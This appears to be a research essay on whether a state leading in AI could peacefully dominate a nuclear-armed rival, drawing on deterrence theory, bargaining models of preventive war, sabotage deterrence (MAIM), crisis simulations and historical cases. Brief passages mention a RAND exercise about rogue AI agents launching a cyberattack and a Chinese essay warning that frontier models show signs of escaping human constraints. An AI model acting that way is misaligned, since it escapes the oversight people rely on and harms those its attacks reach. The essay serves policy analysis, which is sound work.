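All of these countermeasures take time. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that weapons technology used to advance slowly enough for rivals to protect their ability to retaliate, and that AI could make it advance too quickly for that. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), the first submarine in the American Columbia class will take from 2020 to 2031 to build, and even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. If AI did ten years of military research in one, a rival's deterrent could be out of date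 before the rival could replace it.

The leader would also face delays, because it would have to build and launch its interceptors, and other countries would see the launches. A shield is one of the most visible ways to undermine a deterrent, so a rival would probably have time to respond, and it could make decoys in less than a decade. Winter-Levy worries more about AI that suddenly gets much better at analysing intelligence the leader already collects, because a rival might not notice the change.

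Coates's paper on whether AI could bring a decisive strategic advantage should cover this in more detail. Patell and Guest listed it as forthcoming in February 2026, but it doesn't seem to have appeared by early December. They say Coates's doubts rest on several demanding technical conditions, but don't say what these are.

Pimpale lists six conditions for a successful first strike. The attacker would have to stop its rival from launching as soon as it detected an attack, destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and silos, intercept any surviving missiles, and overcome its own reluctance to use nuclear weapons. If the attacker had an 80% chance of meeting each condition, and the conditions were independent, it would have only a 26% chance of meeting them all.

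### How the Soviet Union fell

A nuclear-armed state can lose its allies and much of its territory without being invaded, as the Soviet Union did. When Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, it had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads. In 1989 he let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall. The next year he accepted a united Germany inside NATO, after West Germany had promised about 15 billion marks in grants and credit, largely to cover the withdrawal of Soviet troops. By the end of 1991 the Soviet Union had split into 15 countries. Russia, the largest, had about three-quarters of the former Soviet territory and half of the population.

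The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth give an economic explanation in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000–01). Soviet growth had been slowing for years, so the country was falling further behind the United States. It spent perhaps 15 to 20% of its output on defence, around three times the American share, and also subsidised its allies. Western companies were increasingly developing technology together across borders, and the Soviet Union was largely shut out, partly by Western export controls. Brooks and Wohlforth argue that these pressures made retreat attractive even to many Soviet conservatives.

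The end of the Cold War resembles the peaceful AI routes quite closely, because a richer group of countries pulled ahead in growth and research, restricted its rival's access to technology, and waited. If Brooks and Wohlforth are right, a much larger and faster lead in AI might put even more pressure on a nuclear-armed rival.

However, they mainly explain why the Soviet Union gave up the Cold War, not why it broke apart. Many historians of the break-up put more weight on politics in Moscow and the republics. Stephen Kotkin argues in *Armageddon Averted* (2001) that the Soviet Union of 1985 was stagnant but stable, and could have carried on for years if Gorbachev had not tried to reform it. In *Collapse* (2021), Vladislav Zubok blames reforms that wrecked the public finances and weakened the Communist Party's control, along with Gorbachev's reluctance to hold the country together by force.

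The survival of other communist governments supports the historians' view that economic strain was not enough to cause the Soviet collapse. North Korea lost its Soviet aid in the early 1990s and had a famine that killed at least hundreds of thousands of people, and Cuba's economy shrank by about a third, but both governments survived. The economic and political explanations are compatible, because economic decline may have convinced Soviet leaders that they had to change something, while their decisions determined what happened next. A leader in AI could probably cause a similar decline in a rival state, but it would have much less influence over the rival government's decisions.

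The United States did not choose the breakup of the Soviet Union either. In August 1991 President George H. W. Bush went to Kyiv and warned Ukrainians against "suicidal nationalism". His administration worried about who would control the Soviet warheads if the union fell apart.

Fear of force also contributed to the collapse. Much of the Soviet economic burden came from trying to match the armed forces of the United States and its allies. Gorbachev also spent years trying to restrict Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield, which the United States never built.

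The American advantage didn't last. For more than a decade Russia was too weak to stop NATO from admitting its former allies and three former Soviet republics. It then invaded Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014 and 2022, and its nuclear weapons helped deter NATO from fighting on Ukraine's side. The "eternal 1991" attributed to Amodei would require an advantage that lasts much longer than the one the United States had after 1991.

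### Four ways to lose

Domination of a nuclear-armed state could mean at least four things. The table shows which ones an arsenal prevents, and which would satisfy the definitions of decisive strategic advantage from Bostrom ("complete world domination") and Coates (securing preferred outcomes across all levers of power, indefinitely).

| Outcome for the rival | Does a secure arsenal prevent it? | Enough for Bostrom? | Enough for Coates? |
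|---|---|---|---|
| Conquest | Almost certainly | Yes, if the leader could do it to every rival | Yes, if the leader could also keep control |
| Forced concessions | Usually on vital matters, often not on others | Only if rivals had to give way on everything | Only if they covered vital matters and lasted |
| Loss of influence abroad | No | No | No |
| Internal collapse | No | Only if the leader controlled what came next | Only if the successors stayed compliant |

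The Soviet Union suffered the last two outcomes and made large concessions, but nobody conquered it. Both definitions also require the leader to be able to cause the result, and the United States could not have caused the Soviet collapse at will.

Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* uses a third definition, under which a state has a decisive strategic advantage if it can disable every other state's nuclear arsenal at once without suffering unacceptable damage. A state could meet that standard before its rivals had conceded anything, while one that produced nearly all of the world's goods could fall short because a few of a rival's submarines could retaliate.

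Winter-Levy and Weisiger doubt that even a military advantage that no rival could counter would let a state dictate other countries' politics. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan, neither of which had nuclear weapons, but it could not impose the governments it wanted. These wars are imperfect comparisons because the United States was trying to govern other societies, and a state that wanted only a few specific concessions might do better.

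Part of the dispute about peaceful dominance is therefore about what "dominance" means. If China kept its government and territory but lost nearly all its influence abroad, Fearon could say that China's arsenal had worked, while someone who agreed with him about everything that had happened could say that the United States had won.

The remaining questions are factual, and changing the definition won't settle them. Nobody knows whether AI could produce a reliable shield faster than a rival could find ways round it. The evidence so far suggests not, mainly because the rival has so many cheap options and the leader could never properly test its defences. It is harder to say how a nuclear-armed government would respond to years of falling behind, because governments under strain have acted so differently in the past. Gorbachev's gave up the Soviet empire in Eastern Europe, while North Korea's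 let its people starve and built nuclear weapons.

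## Why a rival might go to war over a peaceful rise

A state that is falling behind could go to war while it still has a good chance of winning. This would be a preventive war rather than a pre-emptive one. According to the political scientist Jack Levy, a state that pre-empts doesn't want war but feels it has no choice, while a state fighting a preventive war wants to fight now because it expects worse conditions later.

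### Why states fight when both would prefer a deal

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995), the standard account of this problem, starts from the fact that war destroys lives and resources, so two states that fight over something end up with less between them than if they had agreed on the same result beforehand. Suppose each has an even chance of winning a disputed territory, and each side's losses from a war would equal a fifth of the territory's value. Each can expect 30% of that value from fighting (50% minus 20%), so both would prefer any division that gave each of them more than 30%. The expectation of gain is therefore not enough to explain why a state went to war.

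Fearon finds two main reasons why rational governments might still fight. One is that each knows things about its own strength and determination that the other doesn't, and has an incentive to exaggerate. The other is a commitment problem. A rising state wants to avoid war while it is weak, so it has every reason to promise moderation. But once it is stronger it can demand more, and its rival will have to give way because fighting has become a worse option. The rival can foresee this and knows that no court or police force can hold the rising state to its promise, so it may prefer to fight now.

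A rival may go to war even if it doesn't expect an attack, because, in Fearon's words, it "fears the peace it will have to accept" after the other side has grown stronger. This can happen even if the rising state has no bad intentions and each government understands the other's motives perfectly, so an AI leader could not solve the problem just by proving that it means well today.

### A worked example

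Suppose a leader and a rival are competing for a prize worth 1 a year, such as control of a region. Both value a gain next year at 0.9 times the same gain now, so holding the whole prize forever is worth 10. The winner of a war keeps the whole prize forever, and the war does 2 worth of damage to each side. In Fearon's model, the leader makes a demand each year, and the rival can only accept it or fight.

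If the rival has a 50% chance of winning now, fighting is worth 3 to it (half of 10, minus 2). If its chance will fall to 30% next year, fighting will then be worth only 1, and the leader will offer it just enough to match that, which is a tenth of the prize each year. The most the leader can give the rival before then is all of this year's prize, which is worth 1. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, less than the 3 from fighting now, so the rival fights.

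| Cost of war to the rival | Its chance of winning now | Its chance next year | Value of fighting now | Most that waiting can be worth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 30% | 3 | 1.9 | War |
| 2 | 50% | 45% | 3 | 3.25 | Peace |
| 5 | 50% | 30% | 0 | 1 | Peace |

The war in the first row is wasteful because each state would get 5 instead of 3 if they split the prize equally forever. But the leader can't be trusted to keep to an equal split once the rival would settle for a tenth.

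With these figures, the rival fights if its chance of winning will fall below about 42% within a year. This assumes that the leader makes all the demands. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) uses a more general condition, under which war is unavoidable only if the best deal the leader could credibly offer is still worse for the rival than fighting. With a 70% chance of winning next year, the leader could expect 5 from a war, so it might in principle leave the rival the other 5. Waiting would then be worth up to 5.5 to the rival, and peace would be possible. Under this condition, war becomes unavoidable only if the rival's chance falls to about 2%. If it falls to between 2% and 42%, the outcome depends on how well the rival can bargain. A decisive strategic advantage in military terms would look much like a fall to 2%.

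The last row of the table represents a war with nuclear retaliation, though a cost of 5 may be too low. A more patient government, which valued next year's gains at 0.95 of this year's, would value the whole prize at 20. Fighting would then be worth 5 after subtracting that cost, and the rival would fight rather than let its chance of winning fall to 30%. But a nuclear war could easily cost a country more than everything it was fighting for, in which case no decline would make fighting worthwhile.

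### Slow declines and sudden jumps

A slower decline gives the leader time to compensate its rival. If the rival's chance of winning a war fell from 50% to 30% over five years, by 4 points a year, the leader could ensure that the rival would never do better by fighting. It would have to give the rival about two-thirds of the prize in the first year and gradually less after that.

The states may also be bargaining over things that make them strong. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) considers two states dividing territory, where more territory means a better chance of winning a war. Fearon shows that the weaker state gives way step by step, even though each concession makes the next demand harder to resist, as long as small losses of territory cause only small losses of strength. The stronger state takes territory in "salami" slices, each too small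 for the weaker state to fight a war over.

In the simplest case, a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory. With the figures from the example, a rival that starts with half the territory gives up 2% of the total each year. After 15 years it has 20%, and fighting is worth nothing to it (a 20% chance of winning 10, minus 2), so it has no reason to resist a demand for the rest. A state can therefore lose everything without a war and without making a mistake.

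This doesn't happen if extra territory adds little to a state's military strength. The two states then settle into a rough balance, unless one was very weak to begin with. Secure nuclear arsenals probably have a similar effect, because a state's ability to retaliate doesn't shrink in proportion to its economy.

Sudden shifts in power are more dangerous than gradual ones. Suppose a slice of territory includes a mountain pass, and losing it would cut the rival's chance of winning a war from 50% to 40%. Giving it up would leave the rival with at most about 2.3, less than the 3 it expects from fighting, so it would rather fight. War follows if the other side would also rather fight than do without the pass. Otherwise the border stays where it is.

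Powell finds that whether war breaks out also depends on the size of the jump. If war destroys a share d of whatever the states are fighting over, and both are very patient, the rival's chance of winning must fall by more than d/(1 − d) to make war certain. The fall has to be more than 25 percentage points if war would destroy 20%, and no fall is large enough if war would destroy half.

Krainin (2015) shows that even relatively slow shifts in power can cause preventive war if they persist, sometimes only after a delay.

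### What a no-attack commitment changes

In these models, the leader's economic growth gives a rival a reason to fight only if it changes the likely outcome of a war or the losses from fighting one. Kocher, in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, gives the example of Japan and Germany in the 1980s, whose rapid growth didn't alarm the United States because neither built a powerful military. Both were also American allies, so the example is less applicable to China.

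Growth alone might be too gradual to start a war. In the earlier 60–40 example, the smaller economy's share falls from 40% to 31% in twenty years and then to 14% in the next ten. If its chance of winning a war equalled its share of output, that chance would fall by only about half a percentage point a year while the country was still strong enough to gain from fighting. By the time the chance was falling quickly, the country would be too weak, so with the figures used here it would never fight. An invention such as a working missile shield would be more dangerous, because it could change the result of a war all at once.

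A peaceful rise can also make defence too expensive for the rival. Powell describes a state that can deter its rival but has to spend so much on weapons every year that a single war looks cheaper. A leading state whose economy kept growing could put its rival in this position by spending a small share of its output on arms.

Growth also matters if the leader could subordinate its rival without a war. Suppose the rival's chance of winning stays at 50%, but by next year the rival will depend so completely on the leader's AI that it must accept any demand. Waiting is then worth only 1, this year's prize, while fighting now is worth 3, so the rival has a reason to fight even though the military balance hasn't changed. If war costs 5, the rival still prefers to wait.

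Trying to hold another state back can also provoke war. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) argues that a strong state may restrict a weaker one's growth because it fears for its future security, and that the weaker state may then choose war even if it is rising. An AI leader that used chokepoints to keep its rival poor might therefore provoke a war without breaking its promise not to attack.

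The promise applies to both the leader and the rival, but the rival has more reason to break it because only the leader gains by waiting. In the first row of the table, fighting is worth 1.1 more to the rival than waiting, so the rival would keep its promise only if it lost more than 1.1 by breaking it.

The leader can demand nine-tenths of the prize next year only because it would probably win a war. If both sides fully believed a promise never to use or threaten force, the rival could keep half of the prize for ever, worth 5, unless the leader had some peaceful way of taking it. But the rival has to believe that the leader will still keep its promise when it is much stronger, and making that believable is a separate problem.

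The leader might also come to regret the promise. Powell (1996) argues that the risk of war depends on the gap between the distribution of power and the distribution of benefits. A no-attack commitment would tend to widen that gap by keeping territory and other benefits where they are while power moved towards the leader.

### Whether being outgrown is frightening in itself

Political scientists argued in the 1980s and 1990s about whether states mainly want to do well or to do better than others. Liberal institutionalists thought that states could often cooperate because they care about their absolute gains. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, replied on behalf of realists, who stress that states have no higher authority to protect them. If today's partner could be tomorrow's enemy, a state has to worry about who gains more. Grieco expressed this as

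U = V − k(W − V)

where V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's, and k is how much the state minds the gap. Suppose an AI trade deal would give the leader 5 and its rival 3. The rival would value the deal at 3 − 2k, so it would refuse if k were more than 1.5.

Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traces states' worry about relative gains to the constraints they face rather than to their preferences. The states in his model care only about their own welfare. If war would do them little enough harm, a state that gains more from a deal now can later use its advantage against its partner, so the partner may refuse a deal that would make both richer. If war would do too much harm, the same two states cooperate. How much a state minds its partner gaining more, which Grieco calls k, therefore depends on the danger that the partner will use force.

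If the rival fully believed a no-attack commitment, k should therefore fall, and the rival could accept being outgrown as long as it was getting richer too. It might still worry about losing influence, or about chokepoints and persuasion, so k probably wouldn't fall to zero. If the rival doubted the promise, it would still fear being outgrown.

Snidal (1991) argues in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* that relative gains have much less effect when the underlying situation isn't a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman's figures for a race to superintelligence illustrate this. By Grieco's formula, racing alone (2 for the racer, 0 for the other state) is worth 2 + 2k, against 10 for mutual restraint, where k is the weight a state puts on the gap between the two payoffs relative to its own. A state would prefer to race against a rival that was holding back only if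 it cared more than four times as much about the gap as about its own payoff.

### Misperception, domestic politics and other states

The worked example assumes that both governments know all the figures. In reality, a rival would have to guess how far AI will change its prospects, and it could start a war over a shift that was never going to happen. It might do so even if it thought the shift unlikely. Suppose it believes that its chance of winning will fall to either 30% or 45%. With a war cost of 2, fighting becomes the better choice once it puts the probability of the fall to 30% above about 19%.

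Kocher describes work by Debs and Monteiro suggesting that secrecy raises the risk of war. If a rival can see a military build-up that will take years to finish, it can deter the build-up by threatening to attack. War becomes possible when the rival can't tell whether the other side is arming. AI research could easily create this doubt because its civilian and military uses overlap.

The people who decide on war may also have different interests from their country. In another of Powell's models, a faction in power chooses a war that is bad for the state because winning would improve the faction's chances of staying in office. The type of government may matter as well. Schweller's *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) reports that declining authoritarian leaders have preferred preventive war and that no democracy had ever started one. Kocher counts the American invasion of Iraq in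 2003 as a preventive war, so democracies aren't a reliable exception.

Finally, the example has only two states. A rival that is falling behind could look for allies instead of fighting, though those allies might later abandon it. Snidal finds that relative gains matter less when there are more than two competitors. A state that refuses a profitable deal with one competitor may fall behind the others, and two states that fight each other may both lose ground to a third. The contest over AI is mainly between the United States and China, which makes it closer to the two-state case, where relative gains matter most.

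## Evidence on whether rivals would go to war over AI dominance

Bargaining models show that a declining state can have good reason to fight, but not how often one would. No government has had to choose between fighting an AI leader and accepting its lead, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from crisis games, public statements, analysts' reasoning about incentives, and the history of states that a rival outgrew or cut off from supplies.

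### Conditions for a preventive attack

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, work through three scenarios and conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms. RAND published a later version as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, quotes the four variables on which its analysis rests. For a leader that grows very fast but attacks nobody, they point in different directions:

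| Variable | What makes an attack more likely | A leader that only grows |
|---|---|---|
| Expected shift in power | It is large, fast and lasting | Small for years, then possibly very large |
| Whether force would work | Destroying a few sites would stop the shift | A few data centres may matter early on, but nobody can sabotage a whole economy |
| What force would cost | The target can't hit back hard | Very high if the leader has nuclear weapons |
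| Whether conflict seems inevitable | A hostile rival will attack or make extreme demands once it is stronger | A believable promise removes the fear of attack but not of demands |

According to the passage Clark quotes, the danger is highest when a government expects AGI to bring both very fast economic growth and a decisive military edge, particularly if it thinks that the change will come quickly and that the first state to get AGI will stay ahead. Economic growth is therefore one of the triggers, but the finding pairs it with military gains, so it doesn't show that leaders would fight over growth alone. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a trailing state can hope to catch up and has less reason to attack.

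Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one, which makes the leader the more likely aggressor. One plausible reason is that a state with AGI knows what the technology can do and may expect it to weaken any retaliation, whereas a trailing state would be going to war on the basis of a forecast. If this finding is right, a no-attack commitment would protect the follower from the more likely kind of attack and give it time to catch up.

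### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to disable any project heading for AI dominance, and they want to use that threat to create stability. They call their proposal "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The sabotage might start with covert operations that spoil a training run and go as far as physically destroying data centres. In their view, no state that expected this response would make a bid for dominance.

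It is unclear whether the proposal covers a purely economic bid for dominance. It lists a transformation of economic competition among the dangers of superintelligence, but it also encourages states to compete economically with AI. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its AI lead into an "insurmountable geopolitical advantage", and that states would threaten projects they saw as imminent threats to their survival. A leader that produced most of the world's goods might have such an advantage without posing an imminent threat to its rivals' survival.

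The distinction could be hard to maintain in practice, because explosive growth would require AI that can do nearly all human work, and a project to build such an AI would probably look like a bid for superintelligence. A rival that wanted to stop an economic takeover by force would also have to strike before the economy had visibly taken off. It could damage a training run, but once the leader had copied the finished model to thousands of sites and built factories around it, there would be no single project left to sabotage.

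Root's RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) models the choice between sabotage and cooperation as a game. If two states play once, each does best by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, although both would grow fastest if they cooperated. This is a prisoner's dilemma, unlike the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe. Real states interact repeatedly, which usually makes cooperation easier. Root also finds that cooperation becomes possible once the model includes dangers that build up for both sides, such as misuse of AI or loss of control. Growth alone creates no such shared danger, so it gives the two states less reason to restrain themselves.

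### Why critics doubt the threat

Three RAND researchers responded to the proposal soon after it appeared. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, question whether the analogy with nuclear deterrence holds. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, restates their main objections:

- Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, so the threat isn't credible.
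- Neither could rely on its intelligence about the other's progress enough to start a war over it, and there is no obvious point at which to attack.
- A state that reached superintelligence before anyone hit it could prevent the attack, so the threat encourages it to hurry.
- Each side would watch the other with something close to paranoia, and a misreading could start a war.

The first objection is weaker against limited sabotage. A state doesn't need to destroy every data centre to delay a project, and a cyberattack on one company's training run might be enough. The lack of a clear trigger is harder to answer. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear trigger because everybody can recognise a nuclear attack. MIRI, an institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, likewise finds in *Refining MAIM* that the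 proposal doesn't yet meet the usual conditions for stable deterrence, which include a clearly communicated red line. A red line for an economic bid would be even harder to define, since there is no moment when growth becomes dominance.

Mazarr also expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps rather than a sudden leap, over a longer period than many advocates suggest and at different times in different fields. No single step would then make one side helpless, and leaders would have less reason to panic. He says most reports on official Chinese thinking support this view. Chinese experts don't see a moment of profound disadvantage approaching, and they consider wide use of AI as important as having the best model.

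That view could change quickly if AI research sped up. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, written at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney estimates a roughly 70% chance that China would expect to be ruined as a major power if only the United States had superintelligence. If it did, he gives a 60% chance that it would respond with sabotage serious enough to set American developers back at least six months, and if that happened, a 60% chance that the United States would yield. Together, these estimates imply a 42% chance of such sabotage and about a 25% chance that it would occur and make the United States yield.

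These are one analyst's guesses, and they don't contradict Burdette and Demelash's low probability of war, because Delaney counts hacking as sabotage. He also counts losing great-power status as ruin, even if the Communist Party stays in office, and a country could lose that status peacefully. On the other side, he notes that many influential people in China doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, and that Beijing may be confident of catching up.

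### Making an attack pointless

Rivals have less reason to use force if it wouldn't work. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw on the Cold War, when the superpowers made their nuclear forces able to ride out a first strike and retaliate. They want the United States to make its AI industry similarly resilient and to prepare defences against a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy aims to avoid disaster whichever way the AI race goes, not to win it or slow it down.

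According to Clark, Burdette and Demelash similarly recommend that, if developing AGI requires enormous data centres, developers spread them out, harden them and build spares. Mazarr also proposes that the United States and China publicly commit not to pre-empt each other's AI progress. This is close to a no-attack commitment, but he doubts that promises alone would be enough because the two countries trust each other so little. He would back them with better intelligence, continued investment to keep America from falling far behind, and protection for the rest of society.

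Resilience protects whoever is ahead, because a trailing state that could no longer sabotage the leader's data centres would lose one of its few means of stopping an economic takeover. It might accept this if it could protect its own AI industry equally well, since neither side could then use force to hold the other back. Mazarr also suggests hiding parts of the AI infrastructure, but this could backfire because a rival that can't see what the leader is building may assume the worst.

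### What crisis exercises show

RAND has used hypothetical crises to study how officials might react. Its *"Day After" AGI Games* page reports hundreds of simulations for policymakers, business leaders, academics and foreign partners. Players usually act as the senior members of the US National Security Council. They discuss a crisis over two turns and recommend a response to the president.

The most relevant scenario is Two Moonshots, which Predd, Chessen and Smith ran six times (*Infinite Potential*, 2025). In the first turn, American intelligence reports that China has launched a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year. In the second, a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks the government for help.

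Players often favoured more investment, looser energy regulation and access to government data for American laboratories. Their other choices depended on what they believed about AGI. Those who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a faster, more aggressive response that would bypass normal government procedures, and they more seriously considered options that could destabilise relations with China. Players who worried more about AI's danger to humanity were willing to trade some of America's advantage for an understanding with China. This fits Burdette and Demelash's emphasis on beliefs.

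Players in another scenario, Robot Insurgency from RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, faced a cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Over four runs, they chose incompatible responses depending on whom they blamed. A no-attack commitment could face the same problem, because the parties would have to decide whether a damaging incident was a breach, a crime or an AI system acting on its own.

*Red Kraken*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes a July 2026 exercise about a crisis set in the summer of 2027. Members of two House of Representatives committees played Washington, and an AI agent played Beijing. The agent, which was trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations, launched cyberattacks on ports. Its choice of cyberattacks is weak evidence of how Beijing would act, because its training consisted largely of examples of cyber operations.

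None of these exercises can establish the probability of war. Six discussions are a small sample, and players in RAND's games choose partly from options presented by their imaginary staff. Participants can be well qualified, as in *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), which describes ten exercises about an AI-designed virus with 119 senior officials, analysts and specialists. But no participant risks losing a city or their political office. Rich Girven of RAND, who helped to run the virus exercises, describes the whole policy field as "still largely speculative".

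The scenarios also don't test how a trailing state would respond to being outgrown, which is the question that matters for peaceful dominance. Two Moonshots examines how Americans react to news of a Chinese programme. Testing the trailing state's response would require a game in which experts on China play its leaders, the American economy pulls away over several turns, and the United States never uses force.

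### States that were outgrown or cut off

Japan in 1941 is the clearest case of an economic cutoff leading to war. It bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States. In July, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the American government froze Japan's assets, and oil shipments stopped. Japan had roughly two years of oil in reserve. Rather than withdraw from China, as the Americans later demanded, it decided to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. It attacked Pearl Harbor to keep the American fleet from interfering, although the American economy was about five times as large as its own.

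The embargo was only one cause of Japan's decision to go to war. Japan had been fighting in China since 1937, and the United States had begun a very large naval building programme in 1940. Japanese planners expected their fleet to shrink from about 70% of the American fleet's strength in 1941 to about 30% in 1944. The embargo limited how long Japan could wait, and its planners had reason to think that any later war would go worse because of the new American ships.

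Before 1914, Germany feared Russia's growth more than economic strangulation. Russia's total output was about the same as Germany's in 1913, though its people were much poorer, and it was using French loans to build railways towards the German border. A programme to enlarge its army was due to finish in 1917. In the spring of 1914 Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, told the foreign minister that Germany should fight while it could still win. Historians disagree about how far this fear drove the decisions of that July. But Moltke was worried about Russia's railways and soldiers, and German leaders had shown no similar urge to attack the United States, whose economy had grown even faster.

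Britain let the United States overtake it without going to war. By Maddison's figures, the two economies were about the same size in 1870, but by 1913 America's was 2.3 times as large. Britain accepted arbitration of its border dispute with Venezuela after American threats in 1895, gave up its claim to a share in any Central American canal in 1901, and withdrew most of its forces from the Americas over the next few years. It could not easily have defended Canada, and Germany was a nearer danger. None of its concessions threatened its government or home territory.

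The later history of the same two countries is a better precedent for peaceful dominance. In 1956 Britain and France invaded Egypt with Israel to regain control of the Suez Canal. The United States opposed the invasion and blocked Britain's access to emergency loans while its currency reserves were falling quickly. Britain withdrew within weeks. It already had nuclear weapons, but they could not stop a run on the pound. The canal mattered a great deal to Britain, but nobody in London considered fighting the United States, Britain's main ally, over it.

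Hand-picked historical cases can support almost any conclusion. Graham Allison's *Destined for War* (2017) counts 16 occasions in five centuries when a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, 12 of which ended in war. Critics object to his selection, and a list of dramatic rivalries leaves out many power shifts that caused no trouble. Bell and Johnson's *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) avoids this problem by comparing many pairs of states, and finds that war becomes more likely when a larger shift in power is expected. This result supports the bargaining models, but it concerns military power, so it can't show whether economic decline would also make rivals more likely to go to war if the leader stayed unarmed.

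Dale Copeland's *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) surveys the great powers from 1790 to 1991 and argues that leaders' expectations about future trade matter more than the amount of trade. States that depend on others tend to stay peaceful if they expect trade to continue, and become dangerous if they expect to lose it. Japan fits this argument well. If the argument applies to AI, a leading state that keeps selling to its rival on reliable terms faces less danger than one that exploits chokepoints, even if both outgrow the rival by the same amount.

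### Sabotage is likelier than open war

Attacks on nuclear programmes are probably the closest precedent for attacks on AI projects. Fuhrmann and Kreps's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010) examined such attacks from 1941 to 2000. It found that states were more likely to attack a country's nuclear programme, or seriously consider doing so, if they had already fought that country, if its government was highly autocratic and if the two states had very different foreign policy interests.

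The great powers have been cautious with each other. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and Soviet officials sounded out foreign reactions to a similar attack in 1969. Neither went ahead. Israel did bomb reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but neither country could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

States resort to covert sabotage more readily than to open attack. Delaney thinks China is much more likely to hack data centres than to fire missiles at them. Around 2010 the Stuxnet worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges without starting a war. It only delayed the programme, and in 2025 both countries bombed Iran's nuclear sites. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) finds that publicly known cyber operations have mostly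 achieved less strategically than expected, and expects AI to change some of the reasons for this more than others.

Data centres have already been military targets. In March 2026 Iranian drones struck Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in retaliation for the American and Israeli campaign against Iran. *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready* (Balents, 2026) calls this the first deliberate physical attack on private data centres. Iran was already at war and wasn't trying to stop anyone from dominating AI, but the strikes set a precedent for other governments considering such an attack.

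American discussion of prevention is also becoming more concrete. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that the American government use a crisis game to work out when and how it might intervene to keep China from building AGI. It also recommends being ready to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China builds it first. These recommendations are consistent with Burdette and Demelash's finding that states are more inclined to attack to keep their own lead than to stop a rival from gaining one.

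### What the two governments have said

The Chinese government has objected to two of the four peaceful routes to dominance. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, published in October 2023, opposes using technological monopolies and coercive measures to disrupt the AI supply chain, and using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' internal affairs. The document contains no threat of force in response. According to CSIS, Xi Jinping cast China as the leader of a new global AI order in a July 2026 speech.

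US-China relations on AI have nevertheless improved during 2026. CNAS reports that Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. After another summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that Trump spoke of agreement on "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China's account said that AI should stay under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements.

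That same month, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on AI governance. It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

The warning is about AI that nobody controls. Such AI threatens both countries, which gives them the kind of shared interest that makes cooperation possible in Root's model. The warning is much weaker evidence of how China would react if America kept control of its AI and used it to get far richer. Governments also have good reason to hide plans for sabotage, so the absence of public threats proves little.

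### How much strain a no-attack commitment could take

A commitment not to attack would probably hold if one state pulled ahead slowly through economic growth. Two nuclear-armed states have overwhelming reasons to avoid open war, the trailing state can hope to copy what it lacks, and China's experts don't seem to expect a sudden defeat. The risk of an attack would rise sharply if the leader's AI began to improve itself and the trailing state concluded that it had only months to respond. Even then, a cyberattack that the trailing state could deny would be more likely than a missile strike.

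Such an attack could destroy the agreement without any state openly leaving it. Training runs also fail by accident, so a leading state that suspected sabotage might retaliate against the wrong state or start planting malware of its own. The incident channel announced in September could help if both governments used it honestly.

The leader's conduct would affect the risk of war as much as its growth rate would. Japan's example suggests that a sudden embargo on something a rival can't do without is the most dangerous peaceful policy, and a no-attack commitment leaves the leader free to impose one. A leader that wanted the commitment to last would have to give up some of the advantages it allows.

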